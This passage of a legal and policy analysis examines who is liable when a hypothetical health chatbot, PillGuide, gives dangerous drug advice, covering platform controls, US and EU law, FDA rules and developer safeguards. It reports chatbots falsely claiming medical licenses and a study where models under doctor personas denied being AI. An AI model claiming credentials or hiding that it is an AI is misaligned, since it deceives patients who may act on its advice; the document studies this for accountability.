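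Checking titles misses bots that claim a license only in conversation, so the platform should also have software ask each flagged bot several times whether it is licensed, because the answers vary. If a bot makes the claim in one conversation in five, ten attempts have about an 89% chance of exposing it. A bot site can also instruct its model never to give a license number as its own and to drop the role when a user seems to be describing real symptoms. These instructions would disrupt some fiction, but sites could still offer fictional doctors.

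The Furry Gang shows why a platform should know who publishes a health bot. Since 2023, the federal INFORM Consumers Act has required online marketplaces to verify the identity of high-volume outside sellers, but only those selling physical consumer goods. Apple's App Review Guidelines apply a similar idea to software: apps that provide healthcare services should come from the legal entity providing those services, not from an individual developer. If a bot store adopted Apple's rule, the weekend hobbyist who built Ask the Chemist could not publish it there, though the store could still let individuals publish bots that don't give health advice.

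Apple also warns that it may examine medical apps more closely if they could give inaccurate information. Reviewing an app before listing it works less well for chatbots than for ordinary software, because the builder can change the prompt or the model on its own servers the next day. At the error rate assumed earlier, a test of 30 questions about dangerous drug pairs would also have only a 26% chance of exposing a mistake. The store would do better to require the builder's own results on several hundred questions, spot-check them, and ask for new ones whenever the model changes. A quick review can still catch obvious problems, such as a bot that claims a license or a medicines app with no database behind it.

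When OpenAI opened the GPT Store in January 2024, it said that builders had to verify a name or website and that it used both human and automated review. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested 782 custom GPTs from the store and found signs that 58.7% broke OpenAI's usage policies. The GPTs were romance, cybersecurity and academic bots, not health bots. Another language model judged their answers, though it agreed closely with human reviewers. Most of the problems came from the underlying model, so reviewing each builder's instructions would not have caught them.

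Platforms rely heavily on disclaimers. Character.AI says its labels were in place before the suit, according to *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots* (White, 2026). The labels did not stop the chatbot Emilie from claiming a license in the same chat. Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told Spotlight PA that she doubts users absorb such notices. A label that calls everything fiction also doesn't help users tell which statements matter.

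A complaint channel should cover what the searches miss. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive material without leaving the app, but a polite, wrong answer about verapamil isn't offensive, so a health app needs a separate category for dangerous advice. Users may also not complain much, because many people who get bad advice never learn that it was bad. In February 2026, Pennsylvania opened a channel for complaints about bots that pose as licensed professionals. It had received 18 complaints by May, very few compared with Emilie's 45,500 interactions.

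The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 offers a model for deadlines. It requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Similarly, a store could suspend a health bot within a day of a credible report of dangerous advice and give the builder a week to respond. If a store promised to do this, courts could enforce the promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo employee assured her that the company would stop them. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim but not a claim based on that promise. The risk of such claims gives platforms a reason to promise less, so lawmakers would probably have to set the deadline.

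Removing one bot achieves little if its builder can paste the same instructions into a new account. A bot site or a model developer's store can search for matching or nearly matching instructions and block them. An app store sees only the app and its listing, so it has to rely on verifying the publisher's identity and spotting the same app under a new name. A cloud host should not read, or be expected to read, its customers' medical conversations to look for bad advice. It can act on a court order or a well-documented complaint about a particular customer, as long as it tells the customer and gives it time to fix the problem where nobody is in immediate danger. In the open-weight variant, closing the rented servers takes PillGuide offline only until the start-up rents others.

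## Statutes and regulators that change the answer

Judges made most of the rules applied so far to PillGuide. Legislatures can override those rules, and a regulator can act against an app before it injures anyone. Most of the new American laws on AI and health don't let an injured person sue under them, but some could help that person win an ordinary negligence case.

### How a broken law can prove carelessness

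If a company broke a safety law, the jury in a negligence case may not have to decide what a careful company would have done, because the law can set the standard. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man was driving his buggy at night without the lights New York required when a car hit and killed him. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the state's highest court that the unexcused lack of lights was negligence in itself, so the jury could not overlook it.

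For a breach of a statute to support a claim, the statute must be aimed at the kind of harm that happened. In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the pens that an animal-health law required, and the sea washed them overboard. The sheep's owner sued and lost, because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading.

Under California's Evidence Code, a court presumes negligence if the defendant broke a law, the violation caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim was among the people the law was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. Some other states treat an unexcused violation as conclusive proof of negligence, while others treat it only as evidence for the jury to weigh.

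### California's law on AI that implies a license

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, deals with AI that poses as a licensed clinician. State law already barred unlicensed people from using professional titles, but according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), it expressly covered only individuals and corporations that posed as medical providers. The analysis cites a Character.AI bot called "Therapist" that described itself as licensed.

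AB 489 extends the old title laws to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses a protected term in its advertising or functionality. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. PillGuide introduces itself as a pharmacist, a profession California licenses under the same part of its code, so it probably violates AB 489. An app that called itself an "AI pharmacist" would have a stronger defense against the ban on implying a human, but not necessarily against the title laws.

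The start-up both develops and deploys PillGuide, so the law clearly applies to it. The model developer can argue that its model used the title only because the start-up told it to. A company that runs both the model and the bots cannot make that argument, so California could use the law against such a company over a character like Emilie, the subject of Pennsylvania's suit. An ordinary app store neither develops nor deploys the bots it lists.

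The state's licensing boards enforce AB 489 and can ask a court for an injunction. Each use of a banned term is a separate violation, so an app that called itself a pharmacist in 200,000 conversations would have committed 200,000 violations. The statute sets no fine of its own. In *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*, an advisory on the law, the California Board of Psychology lists cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline as its tools, and says its investigations may include chatbots and websites. Formal discipline mostly affects people who hold a license. The start-up doesn't have one, but the pharmacist who approves answers in the pharmacist variant does. The psychology board warns its own licensees that failing to check AI output may expose them to allegations of negligence.

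AB 489 gives an injured patient no claim of his own, but he could still use the presumption of carelessness. The committee's analysis helps him show that the law was meant to prevent injuries like his, because it discusses the physical harm that bots posing as clinicians could cause consumers. He also has an answer to *Brown v. Shyne*, the case of the unlicensed chiropractor, because AB 489 targets the false impression that a bot is a clinician, which can lead someone to take tablets he would otherwise have asked about. He would still have to prove that this impression led to his own injury. No court appears to have ruled on the point.

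### California's law on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, codified as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, also took effect in January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs raise the rule in their own lawsuits, without a regulator's involvement.

The defense was more of a worry than an obstacle. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no example of a defendant winning with it. Its one example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a grieving passenger, Jake Moffatt, about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him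 $812.02.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that AB 316 might stop a defendant from presenting any evidence about how its AI behaved. The final text addresses this by preserving evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. PillGuide's start-up therefore can't tell the jury that the model acted alone, but it can argue that the developer supplied a bad model, and the developer can blame the start-up's prompt. AB 316 keeps responsibility with people and companies but doesn't help divide it between them.

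Jurors may blame an AI even though it can't bear legal fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 American adults to divide fault in invented accidents involving generative AI, and 36% gave some of it to the AI system. When the researchers explained that an AI can't bear legal fault, its share moved to the victim or the person using the AI in 27% to 73% of the answers that had blamed it, depending on how the researchers counted. PillGuide's patient is both the victim and the user, so a real jury that behaved the same way could shift the AI's share of fault to him.

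### State limits on AI therapy

Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed laws on AI and mental health in 2025, and all three are in force.

| Law | Whom it binds | Main rule | Who enforces it, and the maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | Anyone who offers therapy, and licensed therapists | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for paperwork and some support tasks but not to hold the therapeutic conversation | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation, $10,000 per violation |
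| Nevada, AB 406 | Companies that offer AI systems, and licensed providers | No claiming that an AI can provide mental health care, and no offering an AI programmed to do so | State health officials, $15,000 per violation |
| Utah, HB 452 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | The bot must disclose that it is AI, and the supplier may not sell users' health information | Division of Consumer Protection, $2,500 per violation |

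Utah is the only one of the three that plainly permits therapy bots. A supplier that files a written safety policy with the state and follows it also has a defense against a charge of unlicensed practice. As with Doctronic's prescription renewals, the state allows the activity and can see how the company runs it.

The Illinois and Nevada laws apply mainly to the app builder, because they regulate what a company offers or programs a bot to do. A developer that sells a general model and doesn't promote it for therapy has a good argument that they don't apply to it. None of the three covers PillGuide, which answers questions about medicines. A patient using the same start-up's app and the same model would have more statutory protection if he asked about his anxiety instead of his blood pressure.

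### Colorado's rule for dividing fault

Colorado is the only state in this group with a statute on how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers, and it covers only certain discrimination claims. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, which its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, called "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14, 2026. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but a pending legal challenge by x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

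The new law covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person, such as whether they get a job, a loan or health care. If a clinic's software ranks patients for scarce specialist appointments and pushes disabled patients down the list, a court hearing a claim under the state's discrimination laws would divide fault between the developer and the clinic according to how much each was to blame. The developer is liable only if the clinic used the software in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. The statute does not create joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows.

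Colorado's replacement AI law also voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination, except where they protect a developer whose customer used the software in an unintended way. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that the liability rules may push companies to keep doing the risk assessments that the legislature no longer requires.

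The statute does very little for PillGuide's user because he isn't alleging discrimination, and the app gave him information without deciding whether he could get care. It also excludes chatbots that answer consumers' questions, as long as nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. Only the state attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and the statute doesn't change product liability law.

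Still, another legislature might copy this approach for injury cases, and the protection for unintended uses would then matter a great deal. PillGuide's developer forbids unreviewed medical advice, so it could argue that it never intended the start-up's use. The section has no exception for a developer that knew about the misuse and kept charging for it, a situation the judge-made sophisticated purchaser defense handles better.

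### The FDA and chatbots that advise patients

The FDA regulates medical devices, and federal law counts software as one if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. Congress made an exception in 2016 for some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

- it does not analyze medical images or signals
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline
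- it supports a health professional's decisions
- it lets that professional review the basis for its recommendations independently

PillGuide does not qualify for the exception because its user is a patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January on how the agency reads the exception, says that the agency's existing digital health policies still apply to device software meant for patients or caregivers. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, summarizes patient-facing decision support as "generally device territory". But under its digital health policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce its device rules against many low-risk apps, and a bot that only offers tips on sleep or exercise may not be a device.

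An app that tells a particular man he can add an antiviral to his blood pressure medicine is harder to call low-risk. The start-up would be the device's manufacturer because it chose the medical purpose. The company that trained the general model did not choose that purpose, provided it hasn't promoted the model for that use. FDA policy also doesn't treat an app store as a manufacturer merely because it distributes other companies' apps.

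The pharmacist variant comes closer to the exception because a professional receives the recommendation first. But the pharmacist would need to be able to check the basis for each answer, and PillGuide gives her an unsourced paragraph, which she has 36 seconds to read at the volumes assumed earlier. The FDA might also conclude that the real audience is the patient.

The FDA has begun to consider generative AI separately. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper sets no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions for the public. The law firm Katten describes a proposal to base requirements on a device's clinical importance and autonomy, and to test devices in a way modeled on the training of doctors. Manufacturers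 might also have to monitor the foundation model their product is built on.

One idea is for a model developer to file confidential technical information with the FDA, which the makers of devices built on that model could then refer to. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would not authorize the model for any use and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective. This would give a small company some of the knowledge it lacks while leaving it responsible for its product. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups went further and asked the FDA to make technology companies answer for the safety of these tools.

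*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the FDA had received hundreds of comments by the time the consultation closed in October. MedTech Dive later reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. So PillGuide's competitors are mostly operating without FDA review too.

Only the federal government can enforce the device rules. Courts disagree about whether a patient can use a breach of them as proof of negligence in a state lawsuit, and PillGuide's user would also have to show that an FDA review would have caught the mistake. If generative AI products ever pass the FDA's strictest review, their makers will be much harder to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst during a heart procedure, the Supreme Court held that approval through that review blocks most state claims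 about a device's safety. Devices that enter the market by the easier and more common route don't generally get this protection.

### Europe's new product liability directive

European law answers several questions that American courts have not settled. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness and treats software, including AI, as a product. An app launched earlier stays under the 1985 directive unless a later substantial modification makes it a new product.

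Suppose PillGuide launches in Austria in January 2027 and the same accident happens there. The start-up could still argue that information caused the injury, and European judges have protected information before. An Austrian newspaper, *Krone*, once recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. In 2021, in the European counterpart of the American mushroom book case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

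The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) proposes asking whether the company mainly gives users software as a tool or mainly uses software itself to deliver a service. On this test, a defective companion chatbot would clearly be a product. PillGuide looks like one too, since the patient operates it and nobody at the start-up is involved. The test is tentative, and the Court of Justice will ultimately decide the question.

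The Institute adds a route to liability that matters more for the model developer. Even if PillGuide were a service, the model behind it could be a defective product that the start-up used to provide that service. The Institute relies on *Veedfald* (2001), in which a hospital laboratory made a faulty fluid, a second hospital used it to flush a donor kidney, and the kidney became unusable. The court applied product liability to the fluid although both hospitals were providing medical care. It has not yet decided whether the same reasoning applies to software so closely integrated into a service.

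The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, but not ordinary anxiety or purely financial loss. PillGuide's user spent days in hospital, so his harm easily qualifies. The Institute warns that causation can be difficult to prove when software only prompted a person to make a harmful decision, and that national law still governs causation.

**Component makers.** The maker of a defective component, including software, is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The injured person has to show that the model was defective and made the app defective, but he doesn't have to show that the developer took part in designing the app, which one of the two American routes requires. The developer is not liable if it proves that the fault came from the app's design or the start-up's instructions, so the rerun on the bare model is as useful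 in Vienna as in California. If both companies are liable, he can claim full compensation from either.

Under the directive, a manufacturer remains responsible after the sale for software that stays within its control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) quotes the US Chamber of Commerce's legal reform arm, which objects that this rule ignores how software keeps changing and depends on how people use it. The objection is fair for a downloaded copy but much weaker for a model that the developer hosts and can change overnight.

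**Substantial modification.** Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the danger. Fine-tuning a downloaded model to act as a pharmacist could well qualify. The start-up could then avoid liability only by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not affected. A system prompt sent through an API is less likely to count, because the model stays on the developer's computers and is designed to follow such prompts.

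The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software unless someone developed or supplied it in the course of a commercial activity. In the open-weight variant, a university that published its model for research would probably be exempt, but a company that released one to win customers probably wouldn't be. Either way, the start-up is responsible for whatever it builds into its app.

**Burden of proof.** Under the directive, the injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the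 injured person need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut each presumption.

A start-up that keeps no records may be less exposed to the disclosure rule than one that keeps everything, since a court can order it to hand over only what it has. The presumption for obvious malfunctions may then help the claimant more. A false "safe to combine" is about as obvious as a wrong answer gets, though the start-up would surely argue that a fluent false sentence is not a malfunction in the way an exploding bottle is.

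The small company could end up worst off. Bertuzzi points out that injured people can always claim from the maker of the finished product, so a small business may have to pay for a large supplier's defect. It can then try to recover a share from the supplier, unless its contract waives that right. The directive expressly allows such waivers to protect small makers of software components, and Bertuzzi suggests that large AI companies may ask their customers for them too.

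An injured person can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so all of this depends on national legislation. The 27 member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into their own law. In December 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to replace its product liability statute, but it is unclear how many countries will be ready on time. Where a country is late, a patient must rely on its old law, which judges have to interpret in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. Negligence remains a matter for each country, because in 2025 the European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which was meant to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove.

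### When the app builder becomes the manufacturer

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, the manufacturer of a device is whoever markets it under their own name. Software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, and its advertising counts as evidence of that intention. The closest precedent for PillGuide is *Snitem* (2017), a French dispute over software that checked a patient's data against the drugs a doctor was considering. The Court of Justice held that a program that detects drug interactions and excessive doses for a particular patient is a medical device.

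PillGuide does the same job for a patient, though badly, so the start-up would need to evaluate the app clinically. It would also need an independent body to assess the app before launch, because software that informs treatment decisions normally falls into at least the second-lowest risk class. National authorities enforce these rules and can take the product off the market. If the app was not assessed, an injured user could also use the new directive's presumption of a defect, which works much like the American rule on broken safety laws.

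The EU's AI Act places the heaviest duties on the "provider". A company that builds an AI system and markets it under its own name is the system's provider, even if someone else trained the model. The start-up is therefore PillGuide's provider, and the developer is the model's provider. An AI system is "high-risk" under the Act if it is itself a medical device that needs an independent assessment. Its provider must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight.

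The case is slightly different when somebody turns a finished general assistant into a health advisor, for example by building a custom version of ChatGPT. Under the Act, anyone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as its provider. The original provider must cooperate and share technical information unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. A developer whose usage policy bans medical advice may therefore not have to help customers who build health advisors, even though they need its help most.

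The high-risk duties are not yet in force. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them, until August 2028 for medical devices. Developers of general models have had duties since August 2025, including informing businesses that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limits. The Commission's AI Office enforces those duties. Bertuzzi notes that a developer that fails to disclose a relevant limitation might face a presumption that its model is defective. Open-source models are largely exempt from the duty to provide this information unless they are among the most powerful.

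### Two American proposals

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is not yet law. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government bring federal product liability claims against their developers. An app builder would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. PillGuide's user would no longer have to distinguish the mushroom book case to show that the AI system is a product, though he would still have to prove a defect. The bill is unlikely to pass soon. It will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Durbin is retiring from the Senate.

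The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has written a template for state legislatures that goes further. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat the developer of a frontier model (one of the most powerful models) as the manufacturer of a product. The developer, distributors and deployers would be jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model, each to the extent that its conduct was a proximate cause. Contract terms that made a customer cover the developer's liability would be void. Courts would then divide the cost among the companies based on each one's part in the defect, its knowledge of the model's risks and how close its actions were to the harm.

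The definition of "substantial alteration" would change PillGuide's case the most. Prompt engineering, attached documents and routine fine-tuning would not count, so the developer would remain the manufacturer even though the start-up's prompt quadrupled the error rate in the invented test. To use the template's exception for third-party changes, the developer would have to prove that someone else changed the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen and that the change caused the harm. The exception does not cover changes that the developer should have known the release would enable, and a company that publishes its model's files knows that strangers will alter them. It would therefore seldom help an open-weight developer, even one whose original model answered correctly 97 times in 100. The developer would have to argue instead that its model was never defective.

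The template would also require developers to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could draw conclusions against a company that failed to produce them. These provisions are the most useful part for a patient whose case comes to trial after the model has been withdrawn, and a legislature could adopt them without the rest. Bot stores might count as distributors because the template covers businesses that make a model's outputs or interface available to others, but federal immunity under Section 230 would still limit claims against them.

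No state appears to have enacted the template, and the developers it targets have strong reasons to oppose it. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 even though it covered only catastrophic harms. A patient's lawyer would favor the template because a start-up often can't pay damages. The objection is that it would make a developer liable for every careless prompt its customers wrote, which would give the developer one more reason to refuse small health apps.

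## Controls to expect from the model developer

The start-up behind PillGuide could have made its own app safer, but only the model's developer can retrain the model, compare requests across thousands of customers and cut off a customer's access. If the injured user sues the developer for negligence, the jury will weigh the burden of each precaution against the harm it would have prevented, as in Judge Hand's formula. A developer that sells access through an API can take all of the precautions below, but one that lets anyone download its model can no longer take most of them after release.

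### Testing health answers before release

The best-known health test for language models is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it contains 5,000 realistic scenarios in 26 specialties and 49 languages. Another AI model marks each answer for accuracy, completeness and three other qualities, using about ten criteria per scenario. OpenAI found that this model's marks matched doctors' marks about as often as the doctors' marks matched one another.

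Models have improved quickly on such tests. HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, covers consultations, documentation and medical research (Becker's Physician Leadership, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 outscored doctors on it even when they had unlimited time and web access (*OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*). Southern (2026) reports that by June the free version of ChatGPT did about as well as OpenAI's strongest models on the company's health tests (*OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). In September, OpenAI added a mental health test, written with more than 80 licensed experts, that covers everyday conversations as well as emergencies (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing MentalHealthBench*).

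Health tests for AI models take a lot of expert time to write, but they are inexpensive to run, and OpenAI has published some for others to use. A developer would therefore have trouble justifying the release of a general model without any health testing.

A good overall score can hide a dangerous weakness. If 100 of 5,000 test questions concern drug interactions, and a new version of a model gets 90 of them right instead of 97, its overall score falls by only 0.14 percentage points, and a slight improvement on dermatology questions would offset that. The developer needs a separate test for each kind of question where a wrong answer can put someone in hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version misses 2 in 100 dangerous drug pairs instead of 1, it would have to ask each version about 2,300 questions. A drug database supplies the right answers, so this is a small expense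 for a company that trains foundation models.

The developer should also test the model with the kinds of instructions its customers write. In the invented rerun, PillGuide's prompt quadrupled the error rate, and testing the model without that prompt would have missed the increase. The developer can't test every customer's prompt in advance, but it could easily try a few dozen typical ones, including "act as a pharmacist".

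### Behaviors an app builder cannot switch off

A developer can train a model to keep certain behaviors whatever the system prompt contains. Broadly, the developer gives the model practice conversations in which the app builder's instructions conflict with a higher-priority rule, and rewards it for following the rule. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on which rules take priority in this way. Anthropic's rules are in *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, and OpenAI's are in its *Model Spec*. The OpenAI rules below come from the October 2025 version.

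| Behavior | Can the app builder switch it off? | Where the rule appears |
|---|---|---|
| Urging a person in immediate danger to get help | No | OpenAI; Askell and Carlsmith |
| Admitting to being an AI when a user sincerely asks | No | Askell and Carlsmith |
| Telling users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere | No | Askell and Carlsmith |
| Giving medical information without a definitive recommendation | Yes | OpenAI |
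| Adding a short disclaimer or suggesting a professional | Yes | OpenAI |

OpenAI also promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, but only in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages API customers to provide the same access but does not require it. The promise therefore covers a person who asks ChatGPT about two drugs, but not one who asks a repackaged app.

OpenAI has a fixed rule that its models must avoid giving advice that could cause someone immediate physical harm if it is wrong. In a case like PillGuide's, the user's lawyer would argue that "safe to combine" is this kind of advice. The developer would answer that the rule's examples involve gas leaks and chainsaws, and that drug questions belong under the separate rule on medical advice, which app builders may override. American juries can usually consider a company's own written rule as evidence, though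 it doesn't set the legal standard of care.

The rules that app builders can override have a large effect when left in place. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 models on mental health questions phrased as if they came from patients, caregivers or clinicians. The models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, 66% of answers to clinicians, and 58% of answers to clinicians' questions about medication. The lower rates for clinicians are sensible because clinicians have less need for referrals, but a model can't check who is asking. An app builder that wrongly told the model that the app's users were pharmacists would probably remove many of the referrals, even without telling the model to leave them out.

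*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the whole *Model Spec*. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These averages reveal little about how models handle medical emergencies. The results are not weighted by importance, so writing three haiku when told to reply with only one counts as much as a more serious failure. Guo and Wolfe also used everyday requests rather than trick ones, and they caution against reading much into the absolute scores.

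*SpecEval* (2025), a separate test of 16 models from six companies, found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but less often on the rule about regulated advice. OpenAI has released several generations of models since then, but it gives two reasons to expect some gap to remain: no training can cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons.

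GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* points out that outsiders often can't tell whether an incident was a one-off or a sign of a wider problem. A developer could settle that question for health apps by publishing how often its model breaks two or three fixed rules when prompts pressure it to.

**Claiming a license.** A health app never needs its AI to claim a medical license, so a fixed refusal to claim one would barely affect honest builders. Novelists and medical schools need AI characters who are doctors, so the refusal could apply when a user sincerely asks about the license or describes real symptoms. Anthropic's rule on admitting to being an AI similarly depends on a sincere question. Spotlight PA's test suggests such a refusal is feasible, since ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim licenses.

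Assigning a model a role can make it less honest about being an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models by asking how they had acquired their expertise and what its limits were. With no assigned role, the models acknowledged being AI in more than 99% of answers. When the prompt told them they were renowned neurosurgeons with 25 years' experience, they did so in 24%, and some described attending medical school. In a follow-up experiment, adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%.

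Diep did not ask the models directly whether they were AI or held a license, and models offered through an API may do better. Still, the results are a good reason to test whether a model claims false credentials while playing its assigned role, and to train it on that specific question instead of on honesty in general.

**Emergency referral.** This rule would not have prevented PillGuide's mistake, because the user wasn't in danger when he asked, but it might have shortened his injury. If he had written that evening that he felt faint, the model should have told him to call an ambulance, whatever the start-up's prompt contained.

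But the developer controls only the text it sends to the app. The start-up's software could cut every answer off after 50 words, and the developer would not see what the user saw. A start-up that did this would itself have a very weak defense. A fixed referral is also unnecessary for some unusual customers, such as a poison center whose staff already handle the emergencies, though it adds only one sentence.

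### Finding the health apps among the customers

The simplest check is to ask at sign-up whether the app will give health advice to the public and which professional reviews it. If a start-up like PillGuide's answered honestly, the developer could refuse it or ask for a safety plan. If the start-up lied, the developer would have a much stronger argument that it had reasonably relied on its customer. OpenAI already verifies that people who sign up for ChatGPT for Clinicians are physicians, pharmacists or certain other professionals, so it knows how to check credentials.

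*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) warns that the companies that adapt models are so numerous and varied that one set of rules is unlikely to suit them all, and that regulation can burden small companies most. That is a reason to ask the questions only of health customers.

Some customers will lie about how they use the model, and others will add health advice after they sign up. To find them, a developer can run software that checks the requests it receives for signs of a health advisor. Suppose it has 10,000 customers, of whom 50 run health advisors. If the software finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other customers, it will flag 45 health advisors and about 100 customers who don't run one.

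| | Health advisors | Other customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | about 100 | about 145 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,850 | about 9,855 |
| All customers | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The share of flagged customers that really run health advisors is

45 / (45 + 100) = 31%

The detector wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary customers, but health advisors are so rare in this example that more than two-thirds of the reviews find nothing.

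A developer should have a person review each flagged account before suspending it, because most of the flagged customers would be innocent, such as a veterinary textbook publisher or a pharmacy's stock-control system. At half an hour per review and $60 an hour, 145 reviews cost $4,350, and repeating all of them every month would cost about $52,000 a year. That is far less than the $300,000 of harm a year that PillGuide alone was assumed to cause, so Hand's formula easily justifies a duty to review.

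A duty to find every app is much harder to justify. The detector misses five health advisors, and a developer that ran it conscientiously would not be careless merely because PillGuide was one of them. The reviews also show only which apps are health apps, so the developer would have to ask the customer whether a clinician checks the answers, which the usage policy requires.

The developer could run a second detector on the 145 flagged accounts. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 41 real cases and one false one would remain. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because medical words that led one detector to flag an account wrongly would tend to have the same effect on the other. The second detector would also miss four or five real cases that the first one caught, so it is better used to decide which accounts people review first.

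Simple methods can identify thousands of health bots in OpenAI's own store. For *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) searched the store for 171 medical terms over three days in January 2026 and found 9,245 custom GPTs. After reading the names and descriptions, they discarded 3,012 as irrelevant, so about two-thirds of the results were real health bots. This was easier than finding health apps among API customers, because store listings describe what each bot does.

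The researchers then used another language model to score 1,500 of the bots against OpenAI's policies, based on their names, descriptions and privacy statements, and classed 49.8% as violating them. They set the cutoff with a clustering method, which divides items into groups even when there is no natural division, so the figure is rough. Even so, the results suggest that OpenAI's store reviews miss many violations.

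The 1,000 most popular bots had the highest failure rate, at 54.3%, compared with 33.6% for the least popular group. About 86% of all the medical bots had fewer than 100 conversations. Twenty accounts had published 26% of the medical bots, and one account had published 690. A reviewer could therefore start with the busiest bots and those 20 accounts. OpenAI could not have relied on user reviews instead, since Ogundoyin and colleagues found almost no relationship between a bot's reviews and its accuracy.

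### What a developer may read

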